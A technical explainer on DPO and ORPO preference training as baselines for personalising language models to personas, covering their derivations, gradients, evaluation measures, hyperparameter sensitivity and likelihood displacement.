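# DPO and ORPO as Baselines for Personalised Behaviour in Language Models

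## Preference training and what it means to personalise a model

Preference training is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt and two responses, one of which is labelled as better. This stage usually follows training in which the model imitates example text, and developers use it to make models more helpful, safer or more pleasant to read. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimisation (ORPO) are two methods of preference training. In their original form, both use one standard of "better" for everyone. Personalising a model means making the better response depend on a persona, which is a description of either the user or the character the model should play.

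### From next tokens to preferences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write a response, the software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of many small steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

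$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the model in training treated as a probability distribution over responses. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11, or about −2.41. No term in the sum can be positive, so long responses nearly always have lower log-probabilities than short ones, which matters a good deal when the preference is about length. If every token has probability 0.5, a response of ten tokens has a log-probability of −6.9, and one of a hundred tokens has −69.

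A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to answer by imitation. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to raise the log-probability of those responses, leaving the prompt's tokens out of the loss. SFT cannot mark a response as bad, and it needs somebody to write the good ones. People often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. A preference pair records such a judgement as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In the standard recipe, the SFT model generates both responses and a human labeller picks the better one.

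To learn from picks one needs a model of how people make them. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden score, its reward $r$, and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1-r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r_1$ is short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2$ for $r(x,y_2)$.

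If two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises that to 95 per cent. Adding ten points to every response's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the rewards have no natural zero.

Before DPO, developers combined these pieces in a longer pipeline. They first fitted a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the policy generated responses, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. Without a further constraint, the policy can drift to text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse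 onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty, a constant $\beta$ times the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence between the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. This divergence is how much more log-probability the policy gives to a response than the reference model does, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they become more different. DPO optimises the same objective with one loss computed directly on the pairs. ORPO also removes the reference model, and its loss is the ordinary SFT loss plus a penalty on the rejected response.

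### One pair, two users

Lambert illustrates style with replies to a user who writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A blunt reply tells the user to run through the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer, longer reply acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across, and gives the user permission to rest.

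Suppose Ana wants terse answers and Ben wants friendly, detailed ones. Ana marks the terse reply as chosen and the friendly one as rejected, and Ben does the reverse. Neither has made a mistake, so more careful labelling would not remove the disagreement. If the terse reply's reward is two points higher than the friendly one's for Ana and two points lower for Ben, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that Ana picks it 88 per cent of the time and Ben 12 per cent. The model describes each of them well enough separately, but a single reward $r(x,y)$ cannot describe both, because it does not depend on who is judging. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the reward as $r(x,y,u)$ instead, where $u$ is the user, and define personalised alignment as finding the best policy for each user.

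How often users conflict in this way depends heavily on the data. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured the share of pairs on which at least one user disagreed with the others in three datasets. In P-SOUPS, whose makers gave simulated users opposing tastes, it was 100 per cent. In Personal-LLM, which uses eight existing reward models as its users, it was 87 per cent, but 30 per cent or more of the users opposed the majority on only 16 per cent of pairs, so most disagreements involved just one or two dissenters. In TL;DR, where five human annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, it was 49 per cent. These annotators were the only real people in the comparison and disagreed least often, so a method that performs well on P-SOUPS may have much less disagreement to model in their data.

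### How a persona enters the training

One remedy is to train a separate model for each user, one on Ana's pairs and another on Ben's. Storing a full copy of a large model for every user takes a lot of storage space, so developers often store an adapter instead, a small set of extra parameters. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, written as the product of two thin matrices. Ana's adapter is trained only on her pairs, so Ben's no longer conflict with them, and DPO or ORPO applies unchanged.

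When each user has a separate model, it can learn only from that user's interactions, which Xie and colleagues note are often too few. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes two methods that share what users have in common. One cuts some users' adapters into pieces and assembles new users' adapters from them, and the other learns a common bank of components for everyone from the outset. Dong and colleagues saw the same trade-off in reward models. One model per user was a strong baseline on their data, but the best method that also learned from other users beat it by up to 6 per cent.

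A developer can also train a single model and write the persona into the prompt. Ana's prompts open with a line stating that this user wants short, direct answers, and Ben's with a line about his own taste. Because the prompts differ, the same two responses can carry opposite labels without contradiction. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, for an agent that operates smartphone apps. They recorded each task twice, once as a privacy-minded user would do it and once as a convenience-minded user would, and swapped the chosen and rejected labels according to the persona in the prompt.

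The prompt's contents make a difference. Dong and colleagues put only a user's identifier in front of the prompt, and their reward model failed to learn the conflicting tastes in P-SOUPS however many examples it had. They attribute the failure to the method's difficulty with strong disagreement. An identifier also carries no information about what the user wants, so the result may not hold for a persona described in plain words.

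Persona-conditioned training of this kind differs from prompting a finished model with a persona, which involves no training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on individual preferences needs a lot of data from each user, risks overfitting to that user's habits and takes more computation than prompting. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that prompts can steer surface behaviour but struggle to change the underlying reasoning, and expects a mixture of the two methods to work best. This view rests more on argument than on measurement, so when someone claims a gain from DPO or ORPO, it is worth comparing the result with the same model without that training, given a persona in its prompt.

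Finally, developers can pool everyone's pairs without identifying the users. Most ordinary preference data takes this form, though few developers would choose it to personalise a model. Any training on such data pulls the model towards a compromise between Ana and Ben.

### What the measures catch and what they miss

Reward accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs that a trained model ranks correctly. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Depending on the study, the ranking score may be a reward model's output, the policy's log-probability, or that log-probability relative to the reference model's. Raw log-probability favours short responses, for the reason given above, so it would overstate a model's accuracy on Ana's pairs and understate it on Ben's.

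Ranking responses is also a different task from writing them. A policy that gives the chosen response a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −90 has ranked the pair correctly, yet it will almost never generate either. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) document a related gap in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO under many settings and picked, at each size, the run with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. On chat benchmarks, these picks were on average 62 per cent of the way from the best run to the worst. At the smallest size, the pick was the worst run.

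An average over users can hide a model's poor performance for one person. In Personal-LLM, the majority's choice matches one user's preference 93 per cent of the time and another's only 33 per cent. Accuracy on personal preferences can also rise while performance on other measures falls. Dong and colleagues found declines of up to 20 per cent on safety and reasoning tests after they tuned reward models to individuals.

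Win rates are based on what the model writes. Two models answer the same prompts, and a third model, the judge, picks the better answer. Mahadik and colleagues list the known biases of judges, which react to the order of the answers, favour longer ones and favour text from their own model. The bias towards length is a problem when the user has asked for brevity. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and three AI judges rate how verbose the models were. The judges' ratings followed word count much more closely than the people's did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.44. Researchers often put the persona into the judge's prompt so that it rates the answers from the user's point of view. The actual user still doesn't rate them, and Xie and colleagues point out that the outcome is a simulation of user satisfaction.

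Researchers who use questionnaires give the model a personality inventory from psychology, often one for the "Big Five" traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, and read the score as a description of its character. The evidence against taking these scores at face value is now fairly strong. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict behaviour in tasks, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found the same for 25 models even when the test scenarios came directly from the questionnaire statements. Contreras wrote new questions about habits specific to language models, such as needless refusals and disclaimers, but the models' answers still had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour.

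Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about how their 11 models behaved. Answers to questions about a specific intended behaviour were better predictors. They had a correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. In separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy. Giving the model a persona in its prompt made its answers more consistent across conversations but did not bring its behaviour into line with them. None of this work tested models trained towards a personality with DPO, so it doesn't rule out that such training changes both answers and behaviour. Still, a higher extraversion score alone is poor evidence that a model is more extraverted.

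Counting actions avoids relying on self-description. Lin and colleagues listed protective steps, such as refusing a permission, and convenient but riskier ones, then compared the agent's steps with those of a human playing the same persona. Their compliance score averages the behaviour that fits each persona, and their non-compliance score averages the behaviour that does not. Both scores are needed because the untrained model had the second-highest compliance of the eight systems tested, at 40.7, largely by taking the convenient route by default, yet its non-compliance was the worst by a wide margin, at 83.7. A further measure, persona distinction, is the share of tasks on which the agent's behaviour differs in the right direction when only the persona changes. All such counts depend on a list of relevant actions that the researchers drew up beforehand, which may omit something a user cares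 about.

### Baselines and their tuning

A baseline is an established method that researchers run on the same data and starting model as a new method, to show how much the new one adds. In work on personalisation, DPO and ORPO serve mostly as baselines. The reported gain is the difference between the two methods' scores, so a badly run baseline makes the new method look better than it is.

DPO's results depend heavily on its training settings. Mahadik and colleagues varied only $\beta$ and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. On a model with four billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. With a gap of that size, the best version would win about 84.5 per cent of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model it started from was 176 points, but the worst settings scored below that model,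 so someone who saw only such a run would conclude that DPO does harm.

The best settings changed with the model's size, the training data and the goal, so copying them from an earlier paper does not solve the problem. For the same four-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for chat benchmarks was a fifth of the best rate for tests of knowledge and reasoning. Mahadik and colleagues did not test persona targets, but settings tuned for general helpfulness could easily be wrong for those too. Giving every method identical settings is not enough either, because a learning rate that suits one loss may work very badly for another.

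*Pre-DPO* (2025) made a more careful comparison. It tried seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and twelve combinations of settings for SimPO, a rival method without a reference model, and then tried four learning rates for the two best candidates from each method. Such a search need not take a prohibitive amount of compute, since Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 20 to 30 per cent of a training run gives a useful ranking of the settings.

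## How DPO works and what the reference model does

DPO needs no separate reward model because, under certain assumptions, the best policy for a reward function contains all the information about that function that preferences can reveal. Most of DPO's known problems come from steps in its derivation that hold only under idealised conditions.

### From the objective to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same KL-penalised objective as the older pipeline, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model:

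$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The prompts $x$ come from the dataset $D$ and the responses $y$ from the policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit inside one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

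$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-r(x,y)/\beta\Big].$$

Now take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the results sum to one. This defines a new policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

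The total $Z(x)$ is called the partition function. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise for each prompt is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward responses.

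Knowing this formula does not make $\pi^*$ easy to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ responses of just ten tokens. DPO avoids the sum by using the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

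The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the preference probability that contains only the two policies. The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and to choose the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

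$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. DPO uses the same loss as ordinary reward-model training, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. Computing the loss requires only the log-probabilities of responses already in the dataset, so the policy does not have to generate anything during training.

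### What the derivation guarantees

Writing the reward in this form does not rule out any kind of preference, provided that $\beta$ is positive, the reference model gives every response a non-zero probability, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to rankings. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in Theorem 1 of their paper. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and equivalent functions have the same optimal policy and predict the same preferences. By the theorem, every class of equivalent functions includes one that equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, and a further proposition shows that there is only one. Ana's taste for terse replies and Ben's for friendly ones therefore each correspond exactly to some policy.

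That result concerns what a policy could represent, and does not guarantee that training will find the right policy or that a finite set of pairs is enough to identify it. It also assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution, with the probability of each response to each prompt set separately. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and changing one probability changes others.

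Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show how much this can matter in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Their example has three responses, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO can fit people's tendency to prefer the first only by raising the parameter. The trained policy then favours the first response over the second, which is the best of the three, and its average reward is lower than the reference model's. This happens even with unlimited data and no labelling errors. The example is tiny, and the analysis applies when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, so we cannot infer from it how often real models fail in this way. It does show that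 the outcome can depend on which comparisons are common in the data, and one user's pairs are unlikely to cover every kind of comparison evenly.

### The gradient and a worked example

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

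A training step moves against this gradient, so the second bracket raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are zero, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

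If $\beta=0.1$ and training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 relative to the reference model and lowered the rejected response's by 3, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the margin is 0.5. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$ and the weight is $\sigma(-0.5)=0.378$. (The appendix of the DPO paper prints the two responses in the opposite order, which would give a weight of 0.622, but the formula in the main text is correct.) The chosen response is now 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one is a twentieth as likely. Even so, the probability of the recorded preference under the implicit rewards is only 62 per cent, and the pair still has three quarters of its initial weight. The weight does not fall to 0.05 until the margin is about 3, which at this $\beta$ requires the two log-probability changes to differ by about 30.

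The weight concentrates training on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. A pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method that raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) works out when training stops changing a response's probability. A small training step raises the probability if the response wins its comparisons more often than the implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the response wins less often. If Ana judged the same pair many times and picked the terse reply 88 per cent of the time, the updates would balance at a margin of 2. But preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair.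 The loss treats that judgement as certain, so no finite margin minimises the loss.

### Starting point, anchor and yardstick

Training begins from the reference model, usually the SFT model that generated the responses in the pairs. But public preference datasets often contain responses from another model, which the reference model might rarely generate. When no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues reduce this mismatch by first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses. They did this for a dialogue dataset, starting from a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters. If a developer does the same with one persona's chosen responses, SFT will already teach the model some of the persona's style, so the SFT model is the right comparison for measuring what DPO adds.

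The reference model also limits how far the policy moves, and $\beta$ controls how strongly. In the formula for $\pi^*$, when one response's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e^{1/\beta}$ times what it is under the reference model. That factor is 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, so a smaller $\beta$ allows much larger changes for the same difference in reward. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

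*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested different values of $\beta$ on two models with seven billion parameters. Weakening the anchor to the reference model generally improved performance up to a point, then made it worse. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports scores for one of the two, Mistral 7B, on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge. The score rose from 12.36 to 16.25 with a weaker anchor, and then to 20.25 with a stronger reference model. An incompatible reference model, such as Llama 3, gave poorer results. These scores measure general helpfulness, and the best $\beta$ for a persona may well be different. A persona far from the model's usual style probably needs a weaker anchor.

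The reference model sets the zero point of the implicit reward. Every response starts at zero whatever its length, which removes the advantage that short responses have in raw log-probability. Because the implicit reward measures change from the reference model, a response can have a high reward and still be unlikely. Suppose two replies are about equally long, and the reference model gives the chosen one a log-probability of −90 and the rejected one −70. After the changes in the worked example, they stand at −88 and −73. Reward accuracy based on the implicit reward counts this pair as correct, but accuracy based on raw log-probability counts it as wrong, because the policy is still about three million times more likely to write the rejected reply.

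The reference model increases the computation and memory needed for training. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Only the policy needs a backward pass, the step that computes gradients, which by a common rule of thumb takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. If the two responses are equal in length and a forward pass on one of them counts as one unit, the policy uses six units and the reference model uses two, so the reference model adds about a third. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. If the policy is the reference model plus a LoRA adapter, they can switch the adapter off to recover the reference model, so they do not need a second copy in memory.

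Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say without giving a source that DPO training takes 1.5 times as much compute as SFT. By the count above, DPO would take about 2.7 times as much compute per prompt as SFT on the chosen response alone, or twice as much if the reference values are stored.

### What the pairs leave undetermined

Suppose both changes in the worked example were lower by 7. The chosen response would then have lost 5 in log-probability relative to the reference model, and the rejected one 10. The implicit rewards would be −0.5 and −1.0, so the margin would again be 0.5. The loss would still be 0.474 and the weight 0.378, even though the chosen response would be about 150 times less likely than before training. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that both probabilities can shrink towards zero in this way without changing the loss. They can rise together only until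 they sum to one.

The lost probability has to go to other responses. The DPO loss has no term for these, although the KL penalty in the original objective covers every response the policy might write. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same DPO loss follows from a modified objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the best policy for this modified objective gives each response in the dataset at most 37 per cent ($1/e$) of its reference probability. This condition is very likely to hold when the dataset has only two responses per prompt.

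*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) analyses DPO on datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair. If the policy can adjust every response's probability freely, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of all rejected responses go to zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. Nearly everything the policy writes could then be text that appears in none of the pairs. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches the minimum but not where it ends, because a preference recorded as certain requires an infinite margin at any $\beta$.

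In DPO's derivation, the reference model anchors the policy only if the reward function assigns a finite value to every response, and a finite set of single judgements does not provide such a function. In practice, factors outside the loss keep the policy from moving too far from the reference model. Learning rates are small, developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum, and a real network cannot change each response's probability independently. These limits help explain why DPO often works.

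The same gap affects good responses missing from the preference data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the loss has no direct signal to raise their likelihood. If none of Ana's pairs contains a good terse answer, the policy can learn to write one only by generalising from mediocre ones.

The reference model's coverage also matters. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three possible responses, of which the reference model can produce only two. A policy can match the true rewards closely on those two and put its remaining probability on the third. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so it does infinitely badly on the original objective. A language model rarely gives a response zero probability, but it gives many responses a probability close to zero.

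*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to the simplified penalty and shows that restoring the full one removes the ambiguity. The full penalty requires a sum over all responses, the kind of computation DPO was designed to avoid, so the proposed method uses an approximation.

### How often chosen responses become less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the effect likelihood displacement. It occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training along with the loss. Pipano and colleagues measured it while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes through a set of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63 per cent became even less likely in each of the next three. The model's summaries also got worse. An AI judge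 preferred them to the original model's 51.8 per cent of the time after one pass, 45.0 per cent after two and 34.7 per cent after four. The experiment used a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of the usual default, so it is a harsh test. It also does not prove that the displacement caused the decline in quality. With the alternative loss that Pipano and colleagues propose, only 4.21 per cent of such responses kept becoming less likely, and the win rate stayed close to 51 per cent, so the model barely improved on the original.

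Displacement also occurs outside the training data, since *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same drop on a held-out test set. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the implicit rewards of a model that handles images and text. The chosen responses' reward rose early on and then declined to about +2, while the rejected responses' reward fell to −25. Displacement therefore does not always make chosen responses less likely than under the reference model, though most of the margin in this case came from making the rejected ones less likely.

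The clearest demonstration comes from Razin and colleagues, who used single-token answers to prompts asking a model whether it agrees with a statement. They ran SFT on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to one prompt at a time. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Most of the probability they traced went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. These figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs. Because each run used one prompt and single-token answers, conflicting examples and long responses cannot explain the falls.

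Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to similarity in how the model represents the chosen and rejected responses. When the representations are nearly the same, an update that makes one response less likely tends to make the other less likely too. The update reinforces whatever distinguishes the two, and when both answers mean "no", that difference may not favour "no". To test this on longer responses, they scored pairs by the similarity of the model's internal representations and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen responses became more likely in the least similar groups and much less likely in the most similar ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

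A second explanation is that SFT on the chosen responses leaves them, on average, little room to become more likely. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can never be positive, because it equals minus a KL divergence, and after SFT the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports the conclusion that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. That is too strong, given the groups in which Razin and colleagues saw them become more likely. The same work describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down rejected text moves probability mostly to whatever the model already considered most likely.

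The harm depends on which responses the probability moves to. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, although the training was meant only to teach refusal. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and losing them is harmful.

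A drop in the chosen reply's probability may do less harm when the preference is about style. There are many ways to be terse, so Ana loses nothing if probability moves from her chosen reply to other terse replies. But pairs for a persona often express the same content in two tones, which could give them high similarity scores. Length may add to the risk, since Razin and colleagues noticed that in the pairs with the highest scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, as it is in Ana's pairs. None of these experiments used persona data, so anyone who trains on it should track the chosen responses' log-probabilities as well as the loss.

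There are two fairly simple remedies. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar responses, as measured by a length-adjusted version of the score, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses also raised them, but by less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained with such a term and found little decline in the probability of chosen responses, apart from a temporary dip, but did not test whether it would have declined without the term.

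## How ORPO works and what the odds ratio does

ORPO grew out of an observation about SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), who introduced the method in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-350M, on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between dialogue replies. They did not train on the rejected responses but tracked their log-probabilities. Both kinds of response became more likely together, and the rejected ones sometimes ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

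During SFT, a step that makes the chosen response more likely usually does the same for the rejected one. Generalisation explains this better than the form of the loss does, because the rejected response answers the same prompt in the same format, often with many of the same words. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studies side effects of this kind, in which learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. Hong and colleagues instead blame the SFT loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct token at each position and so has no direct penalty for the others. Their explanation is not quite right, because the probabilities at a position sum to one, and raising the correct token's probability lowers the total for the rest. ORPO keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty that falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the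 rejected one.

### Average probability, odds and the loss

ORPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token. For a response of $m$ tokens,

$$\log P_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

$P$ is therefore the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, it is the cube root of 0.09, about 0.45. The odds of a response, and the odds ratio of a pair, are

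$$\text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)},\qquad \text{OR}=\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}.$$

With $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the average probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[-\log P_w-\lambda\log\sigma(\log \text{OR})\big].$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response. The second is the penalty, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because $\sigma(\log \text{OR})$ equals $\text{OR}/(1+\text{OR})$, the penalty without $\lambda$ is $\log(1+1/\text{OR})$.

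Suppose the chosen response has an average probability of 0.5 per token and the rejected one 0.4. Their odds are 1 and 0.667, and the odds ratio is 1.5. The penalty is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.511, and the SFT term is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. The total loss is 0.744 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 1.204 when it is 1.

Hong and colleagues read odds of $k$ as meaning that the model is $k$ times more likely to write the response than not to write it. This holds only for a one-token response, because ORPO computes the odds from $P$, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. A hundred-token response with $P=0.5$ has odds of 1, but its actual probability is about $10^{-30}$. Without the averaging, the odds of a normal-length response would almost equal its probability $p$, because $1-p$ is practically 1.

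Averaging removes the advantage that short responses have in raw log-probability. If every token has probability 0.5, responses of ten and a hundred tokens both have $P=0.5$. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) later used the same average log-probability as its implicit reward, also without a reference model.

Averaging also changes how much each token counts. If Ana's terse reply has ten tokens and the friendly one has a hundred, each token in the terse reply has ten times the weight of one in the friendly reply. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that when two responses differ greatly in length, averaging makes it easier for one training step to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The paper derives this for SimPO, but the reasoning should carry over to ORPO, which takes the same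 averages. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) added length averaging to DPO and consistently got shorter answers than with ordinary DPO, which would suit Ana better than Ben.

### The gradient

The log-odds of a response are $\log P-\log(1-P)$. Since $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$, their gradient is

$$\nabla\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\nabla\log P+\frac{P}{1-P}\nabla\log P=\frac{\nabla\log P}{1-P}.$$

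The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and $\sigma(-\log\text{OR})$ is $1/(1+\text{OR})$. The gradient of the penalty for one pair is therefore

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}=-\frac{1}{1+\text{OR}}\left(\frac{\nabla\log P_w}{1-P_w}-\frac{\nabla\log P_l}{1-P_l}\right).$$

(The ORPO paper prints this without the minus sign because its derivation starts from $\log\sigma$ instead of $-\log\sigma$.) The factor in front works like DPO's weight and is largest for pairs the policy ranks wrongly.

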